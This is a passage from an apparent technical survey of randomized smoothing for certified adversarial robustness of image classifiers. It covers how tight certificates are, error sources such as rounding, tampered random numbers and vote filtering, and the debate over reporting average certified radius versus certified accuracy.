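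Cohen and colleagues reply that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. In a 224-by-224 version of a 56-by-56 image, each original pixel corresponds to a block of 16 pixels. Averaging each block divides the standard deviation of independent noise by 4, so the larger image can carry four times as much noise and still give the classifier as much information. If the scores stay the same, the certified Euclidean size is four times as large, but the ∞-norm size is unchanged because √d is also four times as large.

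This argument is compatible with the barrier, because the barrier concerns how much noise is needed rather than how much an image can tolerate. But the argument shows only that increasing the resolution need not reduce the ∞-norm size. It doesn't increase the size at the original resolution, and it assumes that the base classifier learns to use the redundancy between neighbouring pixels. The results of Sun and colleagues fit the argument in part. At σ = 1, their constant-noise classifier was certifiably correct at size 0 on 56.0% of ImageNet images and 48.0% of CIFAR-10 images, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many labels. However, they used different networks for the two datasets, and the argument would allow about seven times as much noise on ImageNet.

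Lyu and colleagues try to reduce the number of entries that matter. Their system uses a first noisy copy of the image to predict a mask that keeps the important parts and dims the rest. An attacker who can change each entry by at most ε has less effect on the masked image, so the second step needs less noise. If the mask keeps a quarter of the entries and removes the others, the noise in the second step can be halved. The mask would not help against an attacker limited only by the Euclidean size of the change, who could put the whole change on a pixel the mask keeps.

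The gain depends on how much of the image the mask can discard. Accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points on a benchmark that Lyu and colleagues built from CIFAR-10 to test adaptation, and by up to 7.7 points on a task about facial features, which occupy a small part of each image. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points.

### Sizes for image transformations

A change in brightness can alter every pixel greatly, so its norm is large even when the picture looks much the same. Smoothing can certify a prediction against such a change if the noise acts on the brightness rather than individual pixels. The program draws one random offset for each noisy copy and adds it to all the pixels. The attack and the noise are then single numbers that add together, and the exact formula applies in one dimension.

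With σ = 0.1 and scores of 0.8 and 0.1, the certified brightness change is 0.106, or 27 steps on every pixel at once. This figure is not divided by √d. However, the certificate covers only uniform changes in brightness, so it does not cover an attack that alters a single pixel.

The formula also holds only if applying two transformations in a row gives the same result as applying one with the combined amount. Brightness offsets meet this condition as long as the program doesn't cut off values above white or below black between the first offset and the second. Rotating a digital image by 10 degrees and then by 5 doesn't give exactly the same pixels as rotating it by 15, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. A certificate for rotation must allow for this interpolation error. Delattre and colleagues mention COMMIT, a system that certifies models combining several sensors against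 geometric transformations.

### Images and text together

Some models take an image and a text together as input, and an attacker may change both. Separate certificates for the image and the text don't cover this, because each assumes the other input is unchanged.

Suppose the top label has a score of 0.8, the noise on the image has σ = 1, and changing one token could lower the score to 0.6. The certified size for an image change is 0.84 with the original text and 0.25 after the worst one-token change. A program could safely report 0.25 for an attacker who changes both, but this may be too cautious, because the worst base classifier for the text change may not be the worst for the image change that follows. Delattre and colleagues solve for both changes at once. For each number of changed tokens, their method finds the largest image change that can be certified from the scores, so the certificate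 is a list of pairs instead of one number.

They tested it on LLaVA-Guard, a model that judges whether a combination of image and text is safe. They selected 400 cases from a collection of hateful memes, choosing ones where the image and the text each looked safe alone but were unsafe together. The attacker could append tokens and perturb the image to make the model call the pair safe. The averages below come from the 100 or so cases that at least one method could certify.

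| Noise on | Image size (2-norm) | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76, with one token appended | 3.07 |

Protecting against one appended token reduced the average certified attack size for images by about 6%. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average certified number of token changes fell from 1.02 with text-only noise to 0.33 with noise on both text and images, since changing one or two words often really does make a prompt safe.

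These image sizes can't be compared with those from majority votes, because the smoothed model classifies a pair as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies come out as unsafe, rather than more than half. At σ = 1, a pair that comes out unsafe on half of its noisy copies gets an image size of 3.91 under this rule and no size under a majority vote. The low threshold makes it hard to change an unsafe verdict to a safe one, but it also means that a harmless pair counts as unsafe if the model misclassifies one noisy copy in 10,000. Certification with 10,000 runs took about 500 seconds per pair, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

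## How close is the certified size to the true one, and what can make it wrong?

A certified size can be "tight" in two senses. It is tight for the scores if no larger size can be certified from the scores and noise scale alone, and the exact formula gives such a size. It is tight for the classifier if it equals the true robust distance, so that some attack just beyond it succeeds. Cohen and colleagues prove that the exact formula also gives the true robust distance for linear classifiers with two labels, but that it can fall short by any amount for other classifiers.

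### An exact match and an infinite gap

Given the exact p_A, the one-score formula returns the true robust distance for a two-label linear classifier at any noise scale. Suppose an input lies at distance d from the boundary. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, and this component is normal with standard deviation σ. A noisy copy therefore keeps its label with probability Φ(d/σ). Using this probability as p_A, the formula gives σΦ⁻¹(Φ(d/σ)) = d.

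A one-dimensional example shows the opposite case. Suppose a base classifier returns label A between −0.613 and 0.613 and label B everywhere else. With σ = 1 and the input at 0, 54% of the noisy copies fall outside the band, so the smoothed classifier returns B with a certified size of 0.1. But no attack can change this label. The band contains the most noisy copies when the input is at its centre, so moving the input in either direction raises B's share, which reaches 70% at 1. A slightly wider band would bring the certified size closer to zero, but the true robust distance would still be infinite.

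The gap arises because B's votes come from both sides of the band. An attack to the right loses some of B's votes on the left and gains more on the right. The scores don't include where the votes come from, so the proof has to assume that B's whole region lies on one side and that an attack could move away from it.

### Attacks just beyond the certified size

To see how large the gap is for a neural network, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. They used only images that the classifier labeled correctly with a certified size R. The attack adjusted a perturbation within a size limit, taking many small steps that each followed the slope of the scores. It changed the label on 17% of the images at a limit of 1.5R and on 53% at 2R.

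R is therefore at least two-thirds of the true distance for 17% of the images and at least half of it for 53%. For the remaining 47%, either the true distance is more than twice R or the attack missed a smaller perturbation that changes the prediction. Some of the gap between R and the true distance comes from the lower confidence bound and the one-score formula used to compute R.

### A second kind of noise

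Any measurement that rules out the worst-case half-space behind the exact formula can enlarge the certified size without changing the classifier.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, count the votes again under a second kind of noise. In one version of their method, DSRS, the second noise is the first without any draws above a certain length. Suppose a label gets 60% of all the noisy copies but 100% of the half closest to the input. If the label's region were a half-space, the label would also lose many of the closer copies, because in high dimensions they are almost as far from the input as the others. The program can then rule out the half-space and look for the worst classifier that fits both results.

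In principle, this can close the gap completely. For two labels, the certified size equals the true robust distance if the second noise covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns one of those labels, but nobody knows that region for a neural network.

A weaker condition is enough to certify large sizes. If the base classifier makes no mistakes on a fixed share of the noisy copies, those closest to the input, and the smoothing noise is more concentrated near its centre than Gaussian noise, DSRS certifies at least 0.02σ√d once the number of entries d is large enough. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this would be 7.8σ. Dividing by √d gives an ∞-norm size of 0.02σ at any resolution, so the second measurement avoids the factor-of-√d loss that limits ordinary smoothing. But a finite number of runs can't prove that the classifier never makes a mistake on the closer copies,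 and this uncertainty removes most of the certified size's growth with d.

The measured gains are therefore modest. The table gives certified accuracy for networks trained with noise, using the best of three noise scales at each size. Both methods used 100,000 runs per image, which DSRS split equally between the two kinds of noise.

| Dataset | Size 0.5, one noise | Size 0.5, DSRS | Size 2.0, one noise | Size 2.0, DSRS |
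|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.9% | 97.0% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 42.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 47.0% | 48.4% | 13.7% | 18.7% |

Both methods in the table smooth with the more concentrated noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise, with the best training methods and the exact formula, still matched or slightly outperformed DSRS.

### The distribution of the scores

When the smoothed classifier averages scores instead of counting votes, the average leaves out useful information about how the scores vary across noisy copies. Suppose the base classifier gives a label a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy. The exact formula certifies only 0.13σ, because a classifier that gives 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest would have the same average. But a score that is 0.55 on practically every noisy copy must be 0.55 practically everywhere, so no attack can lower its average.

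Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, use this information by applying the half-space argument separately at each score level. Suppose a label scores 0.9 on 80% of the noisy copies and 0.3 on the other 20%, for an average of 0.78. After an attack of size L, its average is at least

0.3 + 0.6 · Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.8) − L/σ).

The first term is the 0.3 that every copy reaches, and the second is the extra 0.6 that only some copies reach. Their sum stays above one half up to L = 1.27σ. Using the average alone would certify 0.77σ.

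The program has to estimate the distribution from noisy runs, which reduces the gain. With 100,000 runs and α = 0.001, each estimated share can be off by about 0.006. In the example with a constant score of 0.55, the program can therefore guarantee only that about 99.4% of the copies score at least 0.55, and the certified size falls from infinity to about 1.2σ. That is still about ten times the size certified using the average alone. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with σ = 0.25, using the distribution clearly increased certified accuracy at sizes such as 0.25. The method can't improve certificates based on votes, because a vote is always 0 or 1.

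### The slope of the base classifier

The worst-case half-space also requires a score that jumps from 1 to 0 at the boundary. If the score's slope is never more than 4, the score needs a distance of at least 0.25 to fall that far, so the worst case becomes a ramp instead of a jump. Delattre and colleagues (2025) calculate how much this lowers the slope of the smoothed score after the Φ⁻¹ transformation. With σ = 0.12 and a score near one half, the slope falls from 8.3 to 7.0, which makes the certified size 18% larger. With σ = 0.5, the gain is only 1%, because the noise smooths a jump and a short ramp into almost the same curve.

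It is hard to find a slope limit that is both small and proven. For a standard network trained with noise of scale 0.5, a search for the steepest slope near the input found 19, but multiplying the limits for the separate layers gave 9.7 billion. The search may miss a steeper place, so a size based on it could exceed the true robust distance. Delattre and colleagues therefore call their enlarged sizes approximations. These sizes came closer to the robustness measured with actual attacks, which suggests that gentle slopes explain part of the gap.

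LiResNet, a network designed to have a small slope, is more promising for real certificates. After the same training, its layers gave a proven limit of 6 on the slope, compared with an estimate of 4.8. For σ = 0.12 and a score near one half, that limit would increase the certified size by about 8%.

### Sampling and rounding errors

Even if the program is correct, sampling error can make the certified size too large, with a probability of at most α. That limit holds only if the program uses fresh votes for the final count and either fixes the number of runs in advance or uses a confidence sequence.

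The other faults break an assumption of the proof, so more runs don't help. For example, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds the sum of a pixel value and its noise. The trailing digits of the result can then contain information about the original pixel. A base classifier that uses those digits could distinguish the noisy copies of two nearby inputs far better than the proof allows.

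Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a simple example in which the usual procedure certifies a size of 1.26, although a perturbation of size 0.8 changes the label. They also produced false certificates for CIFAR-10. Their corrected version of smoothing remains valid with limited precision and needs only a source of fair random bits. It takes about as long as the usual procedure for inputs with a limited set of values, such as ordinary digital images. For the image classifiers they tested, the corrected sizes were very similar to the usual ones, so the fault is most worrying when the model comes from someone with a reason to cheat.

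Rounding can also affect the calculation that turns votes into a size. DSRS, which relies on numerical integration, allows for an error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in each integral and always rounds in the direction that makes the size smaller. This doesn't correct earlier errors in the noise or in the network's arithmetic.

### Bad random numbers

Smoothing also assumes that the noise has the distribution used in the proof, but programs usually take random numbers from a software library without checking them. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) tests what happens when someone tampers with the library, using 500 CIFAR-10 images certified with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 runs per image.

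Replacing the Gaussian noise with uniform noise was easy to notice, because the number of correct predictions fell from 374 to 140. Subtler changes inside the random-number generator reduced accuracy much less. The most harmful of them raised the certified size by more than half on 28% of the images that kept their label, and made it 81 times as large on one image. No certified size can exceed 0.80 with these settings, so the correct size for that image was at most 0.01.

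The altered generators passed the standard NIST tests for randomness. Those tests were designed for cryptography and examine the generator's raw bits, while smoothing depends on the Gaussian values computed from those bits. Dahiya and colleagues therefore apply statistical tests of normality to the Gaussian noise as well, and argue that NIST should update its guidelines for machine learning. Users can also take the generator from a source they trust and recompute some of the certified sizes with a second, independent generator.

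Noise can have the wrong distribution without any tampering. According to Dahiya and colleagues, Mironov found in 2012 that rounding made the distribution inaccurate in textbook programs for Laplace noise, which broke their privacy guarantees. PixelDP's certificates for Laplace noise depend on the same kind of guarantee.

### Discarding noisy copies before counting

The formula for the certified size no longer applies if a program discards the noisy copies the base classifier is unsure about and counts only the confident votes. Discarding them usually raises the top label's share, but the formula requires its share of all the copies. If a program discards nine out of ten copies and a label wins nine-tenths of the rest, its share of the remaining votes is 0.9, but its share of all the copies is only 0.09. The proof limits how fast an attack can change the share of all the copies, but not the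 share of the remaining votes, because an attack can also change how many copies the program keeps.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* gives a one-dimensional example. With σ = 1, the filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which the base classifier labels A, and those above 1, which it labels B. For an input at −0.1, A gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the one-score formula gives a certified size of 0.19. But the two labels are tied at 0, so an attack just over 0.1 changes the prediction.

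Dividing each count by the number of all copies, including the discarded ones, fixes this. In the example, the scores become 0.184 for A and 0.136 for B. Their values of Φ⁻¹ are −0.9 and −1.1, so the two-score formula gives 0.1, exactly the distance to the tie. The fix requires no extra runs of the program and leaves the prediction the same, because dividing both counts by a different total doesn't change which is larger.

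The paper, from September 2026, also audits a published certificate that contains this mistake, the one for AuditVotes. The image version of this smoothing method keeps a noisy copy only if the base classifier's highest score is above 0.9. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the filter kept about half the copies on average. Under the published calculation, 60.07% of test images were both correctly classified and certified at size 0.5. The figure was 32.02% under the corrected calculation and 39.17% for ordinary smoothing without a filter.

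The audit also searched for label changes inside the reported size for 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output. It confirmed 12 with fresh noisy runs, and each of these is a false certificate. The perturbations measured between 86% and 99% of a lower bound on the reported size. The sample is small and specially chosen, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur on the whole dataset.

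Some filters leave the certificate valid. If the program keeps exactly the copies that fall in a convex region, such as a box of allowed pixel values, the share of the remaining votes is safe to use in the formula. For some other filters, the remaining noise provably doesn't spread out too much, so the bound from Rényi divergence applies. With one such filter, this approach certified 892 of 2,000 images correctly at size 0.2, compared with 725 for the method that counts the discarded copies. Smoothing without a filter certified 948, so discarding copies brought no benefit in these tests once the certificates were correct.

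### Normalised pixel units

A correctly calculated size can still mislead if its units are wrong. Many image networks first normalise the input by subtracting an average from each colour channel and dividing by the channel's standard deviation. If a program adds noise after this step, both σ and the certified size are in normalised units.

Suppose the standard deviations of the three channels are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25 on the 0–1 pixel scale. Normalisation then turns a change of 0.20 in the first channel into a change of 1.0, so a certified size of 1.0 in normalised units guarantees only 0.20 in pixel units. Reporting it as 1.0 in pixel units exaggerates the protection fivefold. The smallest standard deviation determines the safe conversion, because an attacker can put the whole change into the channel that normalisation stretches most. In PixelDP's terms, normalisation is a first layer with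 a sensitivity of 5.

The simplest remedy is to add the noise to the original pixels and treat normalisation as part of the base classifier, so that the noise scale and the certified size stay in pixel units. Comparing published sizes also requires checking whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, because the same attack is 255 times as large on the second scale.

### What a correct size does not promise

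Even when the certified size is correct, the label it protects may be wrong. When Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with 10,000 runs per image, the smoothed classifier's label was wrong on 30% of the images. A wrong label can have a large certified size if the base classifier makes the same mistake on nearly every noisy copy.

A large certified size does not mean that the base classifier is confident, because a vote counts the same whether the winning label scored 0.51 or 0.99. Kumar and colleagues found very little correlation between certified sizes and the network's scores. Some ImageNet images had a size above 0.9 even though the score was below 0.1. Their method can instead certify that the average score stays above a chosen level, but they warn that this score may not match the real chance that the prediction is correct.

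An attack just inside the certified size can still make PREDICT abstain. An operator who wants abstentions to be rare can rely on a smaller size. For example, with σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.8 on the top score, the certified size is 0.42. For attacks within 0.29, the top score stays above 0.6, and PREDICT with 1,000 runs and α = 0.001 abstains only about once in a thousand predictions.

Finally, the guarantee covers only changes that are small in the chosen norm. Brightening every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour image by 5 steps out of 255 is hard to see, but its Euclidean size is 7.6, far above the certified sizes of around 1 that are typical for ImageNet. The label may well survive such a change, but the certificate does not guarantee it. Publishing a certified size can also help an attacker by revealing which perturbations are too small to work. Dahiya and colleagues report that Cullen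 and colleagues used certified sizes in this way and found successful attacks more often than earlier methods did.

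## How are certified sizes used and summarised over many inputs?

Lecuyer and colleagues propose two uses for certified sizes. If a system can leave some inputs to a person, it can be set to act only on predictions whose certified size reaches a threshold T. If it must act on every prediction, its operators can use the certified sizes from a labelled test set to calculate how accurate it will remain under attack.

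### Acting only on certified predictions

Suppose T is 0.05. An attacker may already have changed the input the system receives. But if the system accepts the label, all inputs closer than 0.05 to the received one get that label. These include the original if the attacker changed it by less than 0.05. So an attacker limited to changes below T can't get the system to accept a label different from the one it gives the original.

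Such an attacker can still create work for the person. Under the exact formula, moving an input lowers its certified size by at most the distance moved. With T = 0.05, a prediction of size 0.12 keeps at least 0.07 after an attack of size 0.05, so the system still accepts it. A prediction of size 0.08 may fall to 0.03 and go to the person. Only predictions of size at least 2T are sure to stay accepted.

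Lecuyer and colleagues tested this use on CIFAR-10. With T = 0.05, PixelDP accepted more than 60% of the inputs, and 93.9% of the accepted predictions were correct. They compared it with a network by Madry and colleagues, trained on attacked images, that gives a prediction for every input but no certificate. Under attacks of size up to 1.1, PixelDP's accepted predictions were more accurate than that network's predictions, by up to 10 percentage points. Raising T to 0.1 made the accepted predictions more accurate but reduced their number.

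The guarantee covers only attacks smaller than T, so PixelDP's advantage at larger sizes is an experimental result that a better attack could overturn. The comparison also favours PixelDP because only PixelDP could decline difficult inputs. Most classifiers make fewer mistakes if they answer only the inputs they are surest of. At a constant noise scale, the one-score formula ranks predictions by the top label's score. A fairer test would have let the Madry network withhold the same share of its predictions. When both networks had to answer every input, they were about equally accurate under Euclidean attacks.

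### Certified accuracy and precision

Lecuyer and colleagues use both certified accuracy and precision on certified inputs. Certified accuracy is the fraction of all test inputs that are classified correctly and have a certified size of at least T. Precision is the fraction classified correctly among only the inputs whose certified size is at least T.

In an invented example with five test inputs, the classifier labels four correctly, with certified sizes of 1.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and mislabels the fifth, with a certified size of 0.5.

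| T | Size of at least T | Of these, correct | Certified accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 40% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 100% |

The five sizes give the whole curve of certified accuracy without rerunning the classifier for each T. The curve starts at 80% and drops by 20 percentage points just after 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2. The mislabelled input never counts towards certified accuracy, but it lowers precision until T passes 0.5. As T rises, certified accuracy never increases, but precision can rise or fall.

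Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy on the test set under any attack smaller than T. An operator who needs only this figure doesn't have to certify predictions after deployment, which avoids most of the noisy runs.

Certified accuracy on a test sample only estimates certified accuracy on new inputs. If 49% of 500 test images are correct and certified, the true share could easily be 4 percentage points higher or lower. Sampling error in the certified sizes matters much less, because with α = 0.001, false certificates inflate certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points on average.

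Accuracy under an actual attack is usually well above the certified figure. PixelDP's ImageNet network with a construction bound of 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% at size 0.09. When Lecuyer and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images with a strong attack, the network was still right on more than 60% at size 0.5 and on 30% at size 1.5. The undefended network fell to 11% and 0% at those sizes. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified figure and the measured one.

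Checking that certified accuracy is no higher than measured robustness to attacks can also reveal faulty software, but only if both figures measure the same thing. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every case, by up to 30 percentage points. However, the attacks were limited in the ∞-norm and the certificates used the 2-norm, a mismatch the paper acknowledges. Measured robustness also included only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, while certified accuracy includes misclassified inputs as failures, so part of the 30-point gap comes from the choice of inputs.

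### Certified accuracy on ImageNet since 2018

With more noise, PixelDP also certified 40% of ImageNet images correctly at size 0.2. A year later, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at size 0.5. Much of the progress since then has come from better base classifiers, while the exact formula for the size has stayed the same.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini et al., 2022) made a large advance by putting a ready-made diffusion model with 552 million parameters in front of a ready-made image classifier with 305 million. The diffusion model removes the noise in one step, so the classifier sees nearly clean images and does not need training on noisy ones.

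The denoised image differs slightly from the original because the diffusion model estimates the noise with a small error. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, train the classifier to tolerate these errors. For each training image, they draw random noise, adjust it to increase the classifier's error after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the denoised result. Their certified accuracies are the highest in the table below.

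| ImageNet | Size 0.5 | Size 1.0 | Size 2.0 | Size 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoising, ready-made classifier | 64.4% | 52.4% | 24.0% | – |
| Dual smoothing | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Sun and colleagues, who developed dual smoothing, reported the figures for it and for diffusion denoising. Every row except theirs uses the best noise scale at each size, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in any of those rows.

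The last row covers only 100 test images, so a measured 74% is compatible with a true share from about 64% to 82%. In the same study, diffusion denoising with a classifier fine-tuned on randomly chosen noise scored 68%, 59%, 39% and 22% at the four sizes. The new method therefore leads by seven images at size 3.0 but only one at size 2.0.

On CIFAR-10, the method helped only at larger sizes. With a much smaller classifier, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 46.6% of images correctly at size 1.0, compared with 39.6% for the adversarial training of Salman and colleagues. At size 0.5, adversarial training did slightly better, at 63.4% to 62.8%.

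*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) also reports better results than diffusion denoising on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, its method gained 6.4% at size 0.5, but an older ensemble of ten classifiers was better at 0.75. Its smaller model takes 53 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, compared with 80 for standard smoothing networks.

Methods without noise also work on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extends the Lipschitz approach to networks with one to two billion parameters whose slope cannot exceed 1. At a certified size of 1, their certified accuracy is up to 8% higher than that of earlier networks of this kind.

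Published comparisons need care because the reported advantage may be relative. Sun and colleagues report a 17.1% relative advantage for dual smoothing over the Multiscale method at size 1.0, where the certified accuracies were 48.0% and 41.0%, a difference of 7 percentage points.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has a more serious problem. It reports 55.6% at size 0.5 and 41.1% at size 1.0 for its own method. For ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5, its table gives 36.8% at size 0.5 and 28.7% at size 0.75, but Cohen and colleagues measured nearly the same percentages at sizes 1.0 and 1.5. At least that row seems to list sizes at half their true value, which makes the new method's apparent advantage unreliable.

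### The average certified radius

Two curves of certified accuracy often cross, so neither is clearly better. Many papers therefore reduce each curve to one number, the average certified radius. This is the average certified size over all test inputs, counting zero for any input the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. For the five invented inputs, it is (1.2 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/5 = 0.46. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5.

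Researchers also began to train networks for larger certified sizes. A size calculated from votes doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, so training methods usually maximise a smoother substitute. MACER, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains directly for larger certified sizes without simulated attacks. Later methods, such as CAT-RS, treat easy and hard inputs differently.

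Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should stop using this average. They reviewed 13 conference papers on smoothing from 2020 to 2024. Ten of these adapted the model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of the ten based that claim on the average alone, without higher certified accuracy at every size.

Their first objection is that a useless classifier can score well. A classifier that always returns the same label gets every vote, so every input that really has that label receives the largest size that sampling allows. More runs raise this ceiling, so the average can grow without limit. (The number of runs in the printed proof comes from an upside-down fraction, but the theorem is correct.)

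The average grows extremely slowly with the number of runs, though. With ten equally common labels, σ = 1 and 100,000 runs, the constant classifier averages 0.38, less than the 0.53 that ordinary noise training achieves on CIFAR-10. Reaching an average of 1 would take about 10²⁴ runs.

With few labels, the problem occurs at ordinary budgets. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that gives the correct label a score of 0.9 on every input, using two equally common labels and σ = 1. The first three rows of the table come from their paper, and the last follows from the formulas.

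| Runs | Always the same label | Score of 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.90 | 1.27 |

The ranking reverses between 50 and 100 runs and again between 100 and 200. Beyond 200, the constant classifier, which is wrong on half the inputs, always has the higher average. Certified accuracy ranks the two correctly at small sizes, where it is 50% for the constant classifier and close to 100% for the other, given enough runs. But certified accuracy can also mislead when most inputs have the same label. If 95% of network traffic is harmless, a detector that calls everything harmless has a certified accuracy of 95% at every size up to the ceiling. Reporting certified accuracy separately for each label would show that the detector misses all harmful traffic.

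Sun and colleagues also object that improvements on easy inputs raise the average far more than improvements on hard ones. With 100,000 runs, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An increase of 0.001 in p_A adds about 0.04σ to the size when p_A is 0.99, about 0.003σ when it is 0.6, and nothing when it is below one half.

The formula correctly gives a much larger size for a score of 0.999 than for 0.99, but treating each extra unit of size as equally valuable on every input is questionable. If attackers can't make perturbations larger than 0.5, raising one input's size from 2.3 to 3.0 adds no protection, while raising another's from 0 to 0.7 protects a prediction that had none.

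### What training for the average does

Sun and colleagues then tested whether recent training methods had gained their higher averages in this way. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. The last row is a method they designed to exploit the average, and the column for size 0 gives the share of images classified correctly with a positive certified size.

| Training | Average size | Size 0 | Size 0.5 | Size 1.0 | Size 1.75 |
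|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 12.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

As the average certified size rises, the share of images certified at size 0 falls. The newer methods produce more images with a correct-label score near 1, but also more with a score near 0. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores well on average but never learns some difficult faces. They also acknowledge that the field has made progress, because the newer methods certify many more images at large sizes.

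Their own method makes three changes to ordinary noise training. Partway through, it drops the training images on which the base classifier scores poorly, which were 20% of the training set at σ = 0.5. It then shows the remaining images more often if their estimated certified size is large. Finally, it changes the direction of each random noise vector, but not its length, until the base classifier makes a mistake. The classifier rarely makes mistakes on easy images under random noise, so this step gives it errors to learn from.

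In its best run at each noise scale, this method had the highest average on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1, it clearly led CAT-RS, 0.844 to 0.815. At σ = 0.25, it only matched CAT-RS, which scored 0.562, since its best run scored 0.564 but its three runs averaged 0.561. This still supports the argument, because a method that openly neglects hard images did about as well by this measure as methods developed over years of research.

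They also report results without turning the noise. At σ = 0.5, dropping hard images and favouring easy ones left certified accuracy at size 0 almost unchanged at 68.5% and raised it at every larger size. Neglecting hard training images therefore hardly reduced accuracy at this noise scale, and most of the loss came from turning the noise. At σ = 1, the same two changes lowered certified accuracy at size 0 from 51.5% to 48.8%.

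Easy images can gain at the expense of hard ones even without training. Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested DensePure with either one denoised version of each noisy copy or a majority vote over five. On ImageNet at σ = 1.5, the vote lowered the share of correctly labelled images from 58.0% to 55.2% but raised the share that were also certified from 40.0% to 45.6%. They explain that voting strengthens the leading label. This helps on easy images, where that label is usually right, but can make the wrong label win on hard ones.

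### Reporting the curve or the scores

Sun and colleagues recommend two replacements for the average. The first is to report the best certified accuracy at each size over all noise scales, provided all methods use the same number of runs and the same α. This suits someone who knows the attack size in advance and can choose σ for it. Someone who has to protect against several sizes with one classifier also needs the separate curve for each σ, because the combined curve can use a different classifier at each size.

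If the number of runs varies, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, measured with about 100,000 runs per input. By this standard, one model is better than another only if a larger share of its inputs reach every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1. Often neither model is better. On CIFAR-10, training with noise alone gave the most inputs above each value of p_A between 0.5 and about 0.65, while other methods led at higher values.

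The distribution also lets a user predict certified accuracy with fewer runs per input, without running the model. Suppose a small device can do only 100 runs per input, with α = 0.01 and σ = 1, and the user wants to certify size 0.5. This requires a lower bound of 0.69 on the score, which takes 81 votes out of 100. In the published distribution for the method that focuses on easy images, 31.6% of the test images have a score of at least 0.81, so the expected certified accuracy is about the same. This is an approximation, because an image with a score of exactly 0.81 gets enough votes only about half the time.

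Papers published since the critique differ in whether they report the average. In September 2025, Hedayatnia and colleagues reported it alongside certified accuracy at each size, and described the average as a measure of overall robustness. The main tables of the dual smoothing paper, from December 2025, give only certified accuracy at each size.
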